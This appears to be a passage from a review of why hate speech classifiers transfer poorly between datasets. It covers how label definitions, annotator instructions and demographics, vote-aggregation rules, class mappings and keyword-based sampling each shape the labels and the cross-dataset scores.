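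If two annotation procedures do label the same posts, it is easy to calculate the effect on a classifier's score. Suppose that of 1,000 posts, definition A marks 200 as harmful and definition B marks 120, with 100 in common:

| | Harmful under B | Harmless under B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful under A | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless under A | 20 | 780 |

A perfect classifier for A flags exactly A's 200 posts. Measured against B's labels, half of these flags are right, so precision is 100/200 = 0.50. It finds 100 of B's 120 harmful posts, so recall is 100/120 = 0.83. In general, writing |A| for the number of posts that A marks and |A∩B| for the number that both mark,

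precision = |A∩B| / |A| and recall = |A∩B| / |B|.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so its inverse is the average of their inverses:

1/F1 = ½ (|A| / |A∩B| + |B| / |A∩B|) = (|A| + |B|) / (2|A∩B|)

Let A and B be the sets of posts that each dataset's definition labels harmful. A classifier that reproduces A's labels perfectly has an F1 score of 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|) against B's labels, which here is 200/320 = 0.625. A perfect classifier for B would score 1.0 on the same posts, so a cross-dataset test would show a drop of 37.5 points, caused entirely by the difference in definitions.

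The difference looks smaller on other measures. The two definitions give 880 posts the same label, so accuracy is 88%. F1 for the harmless class is 2 × 780 / (800 + 880) = 0.93, which brings macro-F1 to 0.78.

A difference in breadth alone lowers the overlap. Even if all 120 of B's harmful posts were among A's 200, F1 would be only 240/320 = 0.75. This is one reason merging an "offensive" class into the hateful one can change a transfer score so much.

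The overlap between two written definitions also depends on which posts are in the sample, so it has no single value. Suppose A and B differ only in that A counts insults to men. In a sample with 100 attacks on minorities and 10 insults to men, the overlap is 200/210 = 0.95. In a sample with 100 of each, from a forum where people argue about gender, it is 200/300 = 0.67.

An imperfect classifier can score above the overlap. A classifier trained on A would score 0.91 on B's labels if it missed exactly the 100 posts that only A marks. This could happen if those posts were subtle and the classifier had learned only the obvious cases. A classifier can therefore transfer well because it failed to learn the finer points of the definition it was trained on.

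Korre and colleagues used a language model instead of annotators to try to measure agreement between definitions. They had Meta's Llama 3 label posts from Gab once with the encyclopedia definition and once with each of the three laws, then calculated F1 between the resulting sets of labels. They report values from 0.50 to 0.75. The Israeli and Jordanian definitions share the most target groups, but the model's labels agreed most for the Israeli and Syrian definitions.

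The exact values deserve little weight because they do not match the counts of shared labels in the same paper. For the Israeli and Syrian laws, the counts imply an overlap above 0.9. The coding is also flawed, since it lists race as the only target in Syrian law when the quoted legal article also prohibits stirring up strife between sects. Even with better figures, the result would depend on how Llama applies a definition, and human annotators may apply the same definition quite differently.

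### Whether classifiers follow their own dataset's definition

Label overlap describes what happens when a classifier has learned A perfectly. *DEFVERIFY* uses an extended version of HateCheck to test how far real classifiers are from that ideal.

HateCheck has 3,728 short English sentences in 29 tests, each of which checks one ability, such as recognising a threat or not flagging counter-speech as hateful. The tests are based on earlier research and interviews with people at civil society organisations. The sentences concern seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Many harmless sentences share words with hateful ones, so a classifier that reacts only to slurs or swearing will make mistakes.

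HateCheck's labels follow its own definition, so a classifier could fail its tests because it was trained under another definition. Khurana and colleagues removed this problem by making the labels adjustable. They dropped the tests of misspelled words, which left 2,968 sentences, and marked each sentence for its target group, how it refers to the group, what it might incite, and whether it insults the group. They also added sentences about men and white people, and about 120 with vulgar language, threats or insults to individuals. An insult to men can then count as hateful when testing a classifier trained on Measuring Hate Speech and as harmless when testing one trained on Waseem and Hovy's dataset.

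They fine-tuned two relatives of BERT, fBERT and RoBERTa, on each of the six datasets, with five training runs per dataset. The classifiers mostly scored a macro-F1 of about 0.68 to 0.83 on their own dataset's test texts, so they had learned something from the data. Their scores dropped sharply on the extended HateCheck, where the two models had largely the same weaknesses.

The failures differed by dataset. The Davidson classifiers should have recognised incitement to violence, incitement to hatred and insults to groups, but did well only on incitement to violence. The Founta classifiers often flagged harmless sentences about groups that their definition covers. The Measuring Hate Speech classifiers missed many attacks on all kinds of groups, including men. The Waseem and Hovy classifiers correctly did not flag sentences about men, white people, gay people and disabled people, but they labelled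 most racist sentences as sexist and often missed sexist ones. Even the Dynamically Generated classifiers, by far the best, wrongly flagged sentences about white people.

Khurana and colleagues then searched the training data for words related to the failures. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, only 64 tweets contain the word "black", and only 11 of these are labelled "racism". Fewer than 1% mention trans people, and just two of those are labelled "sexism". Several tweets labelled "sexism" contain phrases such as "I'm not sexist" or the hashtag #sexist, which a classifier could learn to recognise instead of sexism. Racial slurs come first in Waseem and Hovy's criteria, but the search for variants of two common slurs found only two examples, which shows that a definition can cover something the dataset hardly contains.

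The Dynamically Generated dataset has the opposite problem. The word "white" appears in 746 training texts labeled "hate" and 394 that are not. Many of the hateful ones proclaim white superiority, so their label is correct under the definition. The definition is clear and the labels may well follow it, but a classifier can still learn that "white" itself is a sign of hate and then flag insults to white people, which the definition excludes.

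In Measuring Hate Speech, 120 of the 528 training comments that mention men are hateful. That share, 23%, is close to the dataset's overall 26%, so a mention of men gives a classifier almost no information about whether a comment is hateful. The classifier would have to learn from the rest of the comment, and annotators' inconsistent labels for insults to men make that harder.

A keyword search can only suggest such causes. To confirm one, researchers would have to change the training data, for example by adding harmless sentences with the word "white", and retrain the classifier. Khurana and colleagues describe their search as an early-stage analysis and propose methods that trace a model's errors to particular training examples.

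HateCheck's sentences are not hard to classify in themselves. In tests by Paschalides and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored a macro-F1 of 0.98 on them with HateCheck's definition in the prompt. Its training data may have included some of the sentences, because HateCheck has been public since 2021. But Measuring Hate Speech is also public, and the model scored only 0.68 on it with that dataset's definition in the prompt. Recognising clear hate is now much easier for the best models than matching a particular dataset's labels.

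Khurana and colleagues found that classifiers did not tend to transfer better between datasets with similar definitions. They should have if written definitions controlled what classifiers learn. Classifiers trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset detected more of the other datasets' hateful texts than any other classifiers did, whether or not the definitions matched. They detected about 90% of the hateful texts in Davidson's dataset and 95% in HateXplain, although neither dataset's definition is especially close to the one used for Dynamically Generated.

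This test measured only recall, which may have favoured classifiers trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset because 54% of its texts are hateful. Cutting its training set from about 33,000 texts to 14,000 made little difference, but reducing the hateful share to 10% considerably lowered the classifier's results on the other datasets. That reduction also removed nine in ten of the hateful examples, so either the lower share or the smaller number could be responsible. A test that also counted false alarms might show some benefit from similar definitions.

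### Comparing what the classes contain

Because a written definition is an unreliable guide, researchers can also compare the texts that received a given label. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) did this in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* for six datasets: Waseem and Hovy's, Davidson's, HatEval, the Wikipedia toxic comments, a set of tweets labelled for misogyny, and TRAC, a set of Facebook posts labelled for aggression.

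They represented each word as a vector with fastText, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. They averaged the word vectors in each post to get a vector for the post, then averaged the vectors of all posts with the same label to get a vector for the class. Finally, they measured how close the class vectors were to each other.

Classes with the same or nearly the same name were often far apart. The class closest to Davidson's hate speech was "identity hate" from the Wikipedia comments, followed by HatEval's hate speech. The five closest classes also included "toxic" and "obscene" from Wikipedia, but not the hate speech class formed by combining the racism and sexism labels in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. The sexism class from that dataset was closer to "toxic" than to the misogyny class in a dataset made specifically for misogyny. "Toxicity" and "aggression", both general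 terms for bad behaviour online, were not close to each other either.

Fortuna and colleagues also tested Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, on each class combined with harmless texts from the same dataset. Its F1 on hate speech was highest for Davidson's dataset, lower for HatEval and lower still for the Wikipedia comments. They conclude that each dataset has "its own flavor of hate speech".

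Base rates explain part of that variation. One comparison counted both "offensive" and "hate speech" as toxic, which made 83% of Davidson's tweets toxic, compared with about 10% of the Wikipedia comments. A program that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.91 on the tweets and 0.18 on the comments. But base rates cannot explain the lower score on HatEval's hate speech, because hateful texts make up a larger share of HatEval than of the comparison with Davidson's harmless tweets.

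A more basic limitation is that the averaged vectors mix the effect of the definition with that of the sample. If two teams applied the same definition, one to tweets about a cooking show and the other to tweets about refugees, their hateful classes would contain different words, so their vectors would be far apart. Most of the Wikipedia classes are close to each other, probably in part because they come from the same website and many comments have several labels.

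The same problem affects a second measure, the similarity of posts within a class. The racism class in Waseem and Hovy's dataset was the most uniform, and Fortuna and colleagues took such uniformity as a sign of a well-defined category. But two users wrote most of the hateful tweets that Arango and colleagues could retrieve from that dataset, so the uniformity may partly reflect a few people's habits.

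Classes can also be close together when the definitions disagree. An average does not capture word order or who is speaking, so a post that uses a slur and a post that quotes it to object can have nearly the same vector. If one dataset counts both as hateful and another counts only the first, their hateful classes could still look almost identical. The method also leaves out the harmless texts, although what a definition excludes matters as much as what it includes. Fortuna and colleagues could not explain several of their results, such as the distance between sexism and misogyny, and suggested repeating the comparison with other text representations. A better representation would capture negation and quotation, but the comparison would still use different posts, so it could not separate differences in definition from differences in sampling.

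## How instructions, annotators and class schemes change the label

*On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets* (Awal, Cao and colleagues, 2020) identifies two word-for-word copies of a retweet in Founta's dataset, one labelled "hate" and the other "normal". The retweet says, with a swear word for emphasis, that trans boys should get to play trans boys. Both copies went through the same labelling procedure.

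Two datasets can share a written definition and still label the same text differently. The instructions, the annotators and the voting rule can each change the label. In a cross-dataset test, mapping one dataset's labels onto the other's can change it too.

### Opinions and rules

An annotator can judge whether she finds a post hateful or whether it meets someone else's written criteria. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. Descriptive labels suit research on what people find hateful, while a company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Many datasets fit neither approach, because their annotators get a short definition and have to use their own judgment for cases it doesn't cover.

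To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 crowd workers in the UK and randomly divided them into three groups of 20. All of them labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson's dataset as hateful or not:

| What the group received | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A request to apply criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
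| A request to apply criteria, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters because two people who both rarely answer "hateful" will often agree even if they don't share an understanding of the word. The opinion group agreed 74% of the time, only a little more than the roughly 67% its figures imply would happen by chance.

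The one-sentence definition counted a post as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group, or members of one for belonging to it. Annotators who received this definition agreed with each other no more than the opinion group, which received none. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which tweets their members disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people given so little instruction tend to apply their own views.

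All 200 tweets were ones on which Davidson's annotators had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tweets would probably be higher in all three groups. Half of the 200 had originally been labelled hate speech by majority vote, whereas the agreement figures imply that the group with detailed guidelines gave one of the two answers about 83% of the time. Since members of that group mostly agreed with each other, perhaps a third or more of the tweets would have received a different label from them.

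Röttger and colleagues also placed existing datasets on a scale from descriptive to prescriptive. They could not clearly assign Davidson's dataset or Waseem and Hovy's to either side. Waseem and Hovy's eleven criteria look like rules, but one of them is whether a tweet uses a "problematic" hashtag, which is a matter of opinion. OLID and Founta lean prescriptive, and the Dynamically Generated dataset is firmly prescriptive.

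An earlier German experiment also found that a short definition did little to improve agreement. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, had 56 people judge 20 tweets about refugees. Twenty-five saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the definition did not consistently raise it. A common recommendation is an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable. Even the researchers, who knew the definitions in the literature, reached only 0.38 when they labelled their full set of 541 tweets.

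Showing people the definition affected how often they wanted the tweets banned. Those who saw it said that a tweet should be banned in 32.6% of their judgements, compared with 17.6% in the other group. A dataset that used "should be banned" as its harmful class would thus have had almost twice the base rate with the definition as without it, for the same 20 tweets. Those who saw the definition also gave the same answer on hate speech and on banning in 482 of 500 cases, so they seem to have adjusted their own opinion to it. They called tweets hate speech somewhat less often than the other group, in 32.6% of judgements against 40.3%, but with so few participants that difference could be chance.

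Detailed guidelines make labels repeatable, but they do not make datasets compatible. If two teams write different detailed guidelines, annotators on one team will disagree with those on the other more consistently, because they no longer rely on shared intuitions. This pure form of concept shift is easy to trace if the labels can be linked to the rules, but annotators usually do not record which rule they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording the rule for every text. A researcher could then exclude, for example, all labels based on a rule about insults to men, without having the texts relabelled.

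### Who the annotators are

When instructions leave room for opinion, the labels depend partly on who the annotators are. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and other abuse and found that 78 report nothing about their annotators' demographics and only three report annotators' political leanings.

Annotators' politics and attitudes can affect their labels a lot. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts and then fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black but contained no swearing, including one complaining that there is no white history month. Five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swear words that did not refer to any group.

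Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (r = −0.51) and less racist (r = −0.57). This score alone accounts for about a third of the variation in annotators' average racism ratings. The annotators' race had a smaller effect. Black annotators rated the offensiveness of these posts at 3.85 out of 5 on average and white annotators at 3.59, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

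For the other posts, the correlations were weaker and in the opposite direction. People with more racist beliefs rated the posts in African American English as slightly more racist (r = 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation). People with more traditional values found the swearing more offensive (r = 0.25). Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, but the swearing as more offensive.

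This pattern makes the problem hard to correct afterwards. A more conservative pool of annotators would label fewer anti-Black posts and more posts with swear words as harmful, but moving the classifier's threshold raises or lowers both counts together. That adjustment could work if one pool were simply stricter than another.

The size of the effect in real datasets is less certain, because the study used only fifteen hand-picked posts and asked for people's own perceptions, which lets attitudes influence the ratings most. In a second study with 571 posts and 173 annotators, racist beliefs were still linked to ratings of anti-Black posts but no longer explained a large part of the ratings. Detailed guidelines would probably weaken the link further.

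Annotators can also misjudge a text because they don't know how its author speaks. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) used a program to estimate from a tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in Davidson's dataset (r = 0.42) and "abusive" in Founta's (r = 0.35), but hardly at all with "hate speech" in Davidson's (r = −0.06).

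The correlations alone do not show that annotators were at fault. Davidson and colleagues searched for terms from a hate speech list, some of which are everyday words in African American English, so the search may have produced the correlation. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. Workers said a tweet in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time when they saw only the tweet, 33.1% when they also saw its likely dialect, and 30.1% when they were instructed to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same, so the added information or instructions must have caused the change.

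The wording of the task had an even larger effect. Without any information about dialect or race, workers said that 42.5% of these tweets could offend someone, but that only 26.9% offended them personally. Two teams with the same definition of "offensive" could therefore end up with quite different labels if one asks whether a tweet offends the annotator and the other asks whether it could offend someone.

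Classifiers learn the link between dialect and offensiveness in their training data. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on Davidson's dataset, and it flagged as offensive 46% of the African American English tweets that were not labeled offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in dialects associated with white Americans. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a bias in the same direction in all five Twitter datasets they tested (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019).

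A cross-dataset test can miss a bias that the annotators of both datasets share. When a classifier repeats errors it learned from one dataset, the other dataset's labels will count them as correct. Some of the good transfer between offensive-language datasets may come from shared errors, although nobody seems to have measured how much.

The largest recent analysis, *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), suggests that broad demographic traits alone explain little of the variation in ratings. It covers four English datasets that publish every annotator's ratings. Its statistical models account for how strict each annotator is and how harmful each text is in general, then estimate the effects of annotators' traits, linguistic features of the texts, and combinations of these. In two of the datasets, Measuring Hate Speech and POPQUORN (offensive Reddit comments), no trait had a clear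 effect by itself.

Some combinations of factors did have a clear effect. In POPQUORN, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In Measuring Hate Speech, age made more difference among people with strong political views: older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. This fits with the experiment on attitudes, where the effect of a belief depended on the kind of post and would partly cancel out in an average over all posts. The method also shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so a factor may affect ratings even if the analysis found no clear effect.

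Maurer and colleagues then randomly split the annotators of a third dataset, D3CODE, into two halves with similar demographics. Both groups had rated the same comments under the same guidelines, yet only about half of the clear effects appeared in both. Some effects may have narrowly missed the cut-off in one group, so this overlap does not measure how much the labels differed. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that matching annotators by age, gender and country would make two datasets equivalent.

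In the fourth dataset, the best predictors of an annotator's toxicity rating were whether she was fine with seeing the comment and whether she thought it should be removed. This is unsurprising, since both are nearly the same judgement as the toxicity rating.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that comparing members of a targeted group with outsiders misses how much members disagree among themselves about reclaimed slurs. Expertise also affects labels. In an experiment by Waseem that the paper describes, amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even though both had received training.

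### From votes to a label

Suppose five annotators judge a post and three call it harmful. The post is labeled harmful under a majority rule, or if a single vote is enough, but harmless if the vote has to be unanimous. If one of the three had voted differently, only the majority label would have changed.

The choice of rule matters most for posts that divide people. Let p be the share of possible annotators who would call a post harmful. If five of them vote independently, the probability of the harmful label is

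- p⁵ if all five have to agree,
- 1 − (1 − p)⁵ if one vote is enough,
- 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ if the majority decides.

| Share who would call the post harmful | Unanimity | Majority | Any vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.1% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 40% | 1% | 32% | 92% |
| 60% | 8% | 68% | 99% |
| 90% | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The majority rule reflects general opinion best, but it is unreliable for contested posts. If 60% of people would call a post harmful, a group of five has a 68% chance of labelling it harmful by majority, so two separate groups will disagree 43% of the time. This would explain why the two copies of the retweet about trans boys have different labels, since Awal and colleagues suspect that different people labelled them. More than 10% of the tweets in Founta's dataset are retweets, and Awal and colleagues report that most of these have inconsistent labels.

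They also looked for inconsistencies among tweets that are similar but not identical. They trained five classifiers on each of three datasets and picked out the tweets that at least three of the five got wrong. For each of these tweets, they searched the dataset for the one with the most similar words and compared the two labels. In Davidson's dataset, 934 of these tweets were labelled hate speech, and for 760 of them (81%) the most similar tweet was labelled "offensive".

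That figure is less serious than it sounds, and the identical retweets are much better evidence. Since 77% of all tweets in the dataset are labelled "offensive", a tweet picked at random would have matched almost as often. Similar words can also carry different meanings, and the selection favours mismatches because classifiers tend to fail on tweets that resemble those of another class.

Random inconsistency in labelling lowers the score of every classifier on the affected test texts, including one trained on the same dataset, so it does not by itself explain why classifiers do worse on a second dataset. Systematic differences in how votes become labels can help explain it. Of the datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 48 use a simple majority and 27 use additional annotators. Others use meetings to settle disagreements, count ties as harmful, or have their own threshold for the number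 of harmful votes. Nine exclude texts on which annotators disagree, which makes a dataset look cleaner but removes the kinds of text that will be hardest to classify in other data.

Changing the rule for combining annotators' votes can affect the labels as much as changing the definition. In Davidson's dataset, 5% of tweets are hate speech by majority vote, but only 1.3% are by unanimous vote. The overlap between the two sets of hate speech labels is 2 × 1.3 / (5 + 1.3) = 0.41, even though the tweets, annotators and definition are the same.

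When language models replace human annotators, the rule for combining their labels still affects which texts count as hateful. Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, had four models label 240,647 web texts and combined the results in three ways. Their "majority voting" rule needs only two of the four models, so a tie counts as hate, and it marked 4,717 texts as hateful. Averaging the models' probabilities marked 3,994. A small classifier trained on human labels to decide how much weight to give each model marked 3,122. Even if all 3,122 of these texts were among the 4,717, the overlap between the two sets (Dice coefficient) would be only 0.80.

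### Converting one set of classes into another

Label mappings most often reduce each dataset's classes to two. These are the shares of harmful texts under a narrow mapping, which counts only hate speech, and a broad one, which adds the offensive or abusive class. They follow from the class sizes that Khurana and colleagues list in *DEFVERIFY*:

| Dataset | Narrow: hate only | Broad: hate plus offensive or abusive | Overlap between the two mappings |
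|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 5.8% | 5.8 + 77.4 = 83.2% | 0.13 |
| Founta | 5.0% | 5.0 + 27.2 = 32.2% | 0.27 |
| HateXplain | 30.9% | 30.9 + 28.5 = 59.4% | 0.68 |

The choice of mapping for Davidson's tweets changes the labels more than any other choice described so far, and is made in one line of code.

The mapping also changes how similar two datasets appear. Davidson's and Founta's datasets have almost the same base rate under the narrow mapping but differ by 51 percentage points under the broad one, which adds a large prior shift to any other differences between them. Founta's dataset and HateXplain have different base rates under either mapping.

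Smaller decisions also change the shares. The figures for Founta count spam, 14.0% of the dataset, as harmless. Without the spam, the shares rise to 5.8% and 37.4%. The figures for HateXplain follow the usual order of counting votes before merging "hateful" and "offensive", which leaves out the 4.5% of posts that got one vote for each class. Merging first gives these posts two harmful votes out of three, so all of them become harmful and the broad share rises to 61.2%.

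Class names are a poor guide to which classes belong together. Founta and colleagues complained that earlier researchers had mostly used such labels interchangeably or chosen them at random. According to Yin and Zubiaga, Founta's team merged "abusive" and "offensive" because the two turned out to be so similar in a trial round, although other researchers reserve "abusive" for intentional harm. Bigoulaeva and colleagues matched classes by what they cover, so that they could test a classifier trained on English posts from Stormfront on a German dataset with the classes "profanity", "insult", "abuse" and "other". They paired the English class "hate" with the German "abuse" because both require an attack on a group or on someone as its representative. Merging everything offensive would have included insults aimed at individuals, which the English dataset does not count as hate.

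In the part of their study that uses human labels, Dang and colleagues converted sixteen datasets in English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese to two classes, "Hate" and "Neutral". Twelve already had two classes. In Davidson's dataset, HateXplain and a Vietnamese dataset, they merged "offensive" into "Hate", and in a fourth they merged implicit and explicit abuse. The resulting share labelled "Hate" ranges from 6% in a Spanish dataset to 83% in Davidson's.

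Davidson's dataset and HateXplain are the largest of the seven English datasets, so they dominate the "Hate" class. If their training texts have the same mix of classes as the full datasets, about 60% of the English training examples marked "Hate" were originally labeled "offensive". For the tweets from Davidson's dataset, the "Hate" label contradicts the annotators, who chose "offensive but not hate speech".

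Dang and colleagues acknowledge that merging such different categories is a simplification. They warn readers comparing datasets that it may inflate apparent recall on those whose harmful class was already broad. This is probably because the obvious swearing and insults in a broad class are easy to find, so recall can be high even if the classifier misses most of the narrowly defined hate speech.

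Researchers who merge classes can reply that there is no other way to compare datasets at all. The class schemes differ so much that a yes-or-no label is all they have in common. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) gives this kind of reason for counting every hate or toxicity score above 0 as positive, namely "direct comparison" with other models. (A graded severity scale would keep the difference between mildly and extremely toxic, but most datasets don't have one.)

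In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 34 of the 135 datasets have only two classes, and another 43 start with a yes-or-no decision and add subclasses afterwards. The annotators of these 77 datasets made a two-class decision themselves, so nobody has to merge classes later. But one dataset's decision may be about hate and another's about any offensive language. A classifier trained on one can be scored on the other because both have two classes, but that doesn't justify interpreting the score as a measure of the same thing.

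Merging classes isn't always necessary. Khurana and colleagues counted only hate outputs in their cross-dataset tests, but kept the offensive and abusive classes in training so that the models could learn how these differ from hate speech. This doesn't help when the training set never separated hate speech from offensive or abusive language.

A two-class mapping is defensible if the merged class matches a decision someone has to make. A moderation team that sends all offensive posts to human reviewers doesn't need to separate hate speech first, so the broad mapping of Davidson's dataset is reasonable for that purpose. The merged class should then be called offensive language, and the other dataset's harmful class should be equally broad. If the purpose is to find hate speech, the narrow mapping is right, even though it leaves only about 1,400 hateful tweets in Davidson's dataset.

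When the purpose doesn't settle which mapping to use, researchers can run the test under both. If one training set transfers better than another under only one mapping, the result reflects the mapping more than the training sets. Researchers can also report how often the classifier flags texts from each original class, as Gröndahl and colleagues did for the tweets labeled offensive in Davidson's dataset. Readers can then decide whether to count those flags as errors.

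## How texts are chosen: keywords, topics and authors

Dataset creators rarely choose texts for annotators at random, because too few would be harmful. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 random tweets from a single day, in eight languages and from four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. At that rate, annotators would have to label 200,000 tweets to find about 1,400 hateful ones, the number in Davidson's dataset. Most creators therefore first search for texts that are likely to be harmful, and this search affects what a classifier can learn.

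### Ways of searching

The most common method is to search for texts that contain words from a list. This finds only the hate that uses those words. The test texts come from the same search, so a good test score cannot show what the list missed. Random sampling avoids this problem but is very inefficient, as *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out.

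Keyword lists differ a lot between datasets. According to Yin and Zubiaga, Waseem and Hovy searched for slurs and terms about minorities, while Basile and colleagues also used neutral words and polarised hashtags. Founta's team supplemented a random sample with tweets that had negative sentiment and contained words from two lists of offensive terms. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) notes that the best results on keyword-based datasets drop substantially on datasets built from other keywords.

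Some dataset creators instead choose which people or pages to collect from. For HatEval, Basile and colleagues monitored likely victims of hate as well as known haters. The TRAC dataset on aggression comes from Facebook pages chosen because their topics tend to provoke abuse.

Researchers can also use a classifier to find texts. The HASOC organisers used a simple one to pick out likely hate from an archive of tweets. It picked about 5,700 of 24,000 Hindi tweets but only 150 of 12,500 German ones. A dataset built this way may contain mostly the kinds of hate that an existing classifier already recognises.

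In adversarial writing, annotators write texts meant to fool the current version of a classifier, as they did for the Dynamically Generated dataset. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2026) counts 83% of that dataset's hate as implicit, compared with 34% in AbuseEval, a set of real tweets. Adversarial writing provides many hard examples, but how often each kind occurs depends on one model's weaknesses and the annotators' imagination, so these frequencies are weak evidence of what people post.

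### Football and three accounts

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared six datasets. Three began as random samples, to which the creators added likely abuse, for example comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked. The creators of the other three chose particular topics. Wiegand and colleagues merged all harmful classes into one and trained the same simple fastText classifier on each dataset:

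| Dataset | How the creators found texts | Abusive posts with a listed abusive word | Macro-F1 on the same dataset | Average macro-F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia/Kaggle | Random, then boosted | 77% | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Founta | Random, then boosted | 76% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Razavi (various sources) | Random, then boosted | 65% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Warner (various sources) | Chosen topics | 51% | 0.72 | 0.55 |
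| Waseem and Hovy | Chosen topics | 44% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| TRAC | Chosen topics | 33% | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Abuse without abusive words is harder to learn, so scores on the same dataset mostly fall as the share of explicit abuse falls. Waseem and Hovy's dataset is the exception. To find out why, Wiegand and colleagues ranked each word w by its pointwise mutual information with abuse:

PMI(w, abuse) = log [P(abuse | w) / P(abuse)]

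A word is associated with abuse if posts containing it are abusive more often than posts in general. In Founta's dataset, the ten words most strongly associated with abuse are nearly all swear words, slurs and insults. In Waseem and Hovy's, they include "commentator", "football", "announcer", "sport" and "driver". Many of the tweets in that dataset discuss whether women should commentate on football, and those tweets are often sexist.

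The other topic-based datasets have similar problems. In Warner's dataset, "Hollywood" and "CBS" are among the best predictors of abuse because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the media. Almost 80% of the posts that contain the word "Jew" are abusive, compared with 14% of all posts. In TRAC, common Arabic first names predict abuse.

Wiegand and colleagues then tested the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets with 500 other random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but a manual check found that at most 5% were abusive, so more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong.

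Removing just 25 such topic words from Waseem and Hovy's dataset lowered macro-F1 on it from 0.80 to 0.75. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 0.76, so the search terms had also become clues to the label. For example, "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abuse and "gamergate" with harmless tweets. Both experiments understate the problem because other accidental clues remained in the data.

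A classifier can also use a tweet's author as a clue to its label, as Arango and colleagues' test on new users showed. Wiegand and colleagues found that one account wrote 99% of the tweets labelled racist in the dataset, and two others wrote more than 70% of those labelled sexist. Two research teams had given their classifiers information about the author and reported good results, but they had tested the method only on this dataset.

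In the cross-dataset tests, classifiers trained on one of the three boosted random samples scored between 0.70 and 0.86 on the other two. All other pairs scored between 0.49 and 0.69, averaging 0.60. Of the six datasets, the boosted random samples also contain the most explicit abuse, so these results can't separate the effect of less biased sampling from that of explicit abuse.

Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared sampling methods within the same source of texts. They drew some samples from the Wikipedia comments at random and others using topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism", then did the same with comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform. Macro-F1 was lower for the topic samples than for the random ones, by 7 points on Wikipedia and 3 points on Civil Comments. Switching from Wikipedia to Civil Comments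 made a difference of about 16 points with random sampling. Razo and Kübler conclude that the source can matter more than the sampling method.

However, they tested each classifier only on the kind of sample it was trained on, so the experiment measures how hard each sample is to learn, not how well a classifier transfers. Their more damaging finding is that the list of abusive words Wiegand and colleagues used matched 91% of the abusive Wikipedia comments in one sample, but also 77% of the harmless ones. The shares of explicit abuse in the table above are therefore rough.

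### Wikipedia's own topics

Harmless texts can also be unrepresentative. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, sorted about 160,000 Wikipedia comments with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It uses no harm labels. They settled on 20 topics, assigned each comment to its most likely topic, and read the top words to sort the topics into three categories:

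- Two topics consist of general words such as "think" and "time". They cover 26% of all comments and nearly half of the toxic ones.
- Seven contain swear words or terms linked to religion, nationality, sexuality or personal attacks. They cover 20% of all comments and about a third of the toxic ones.
- Eleven concern matters such as editing, sources, copyright and page layout. They cover 54% of all comments but only 18% of the toxic ones.

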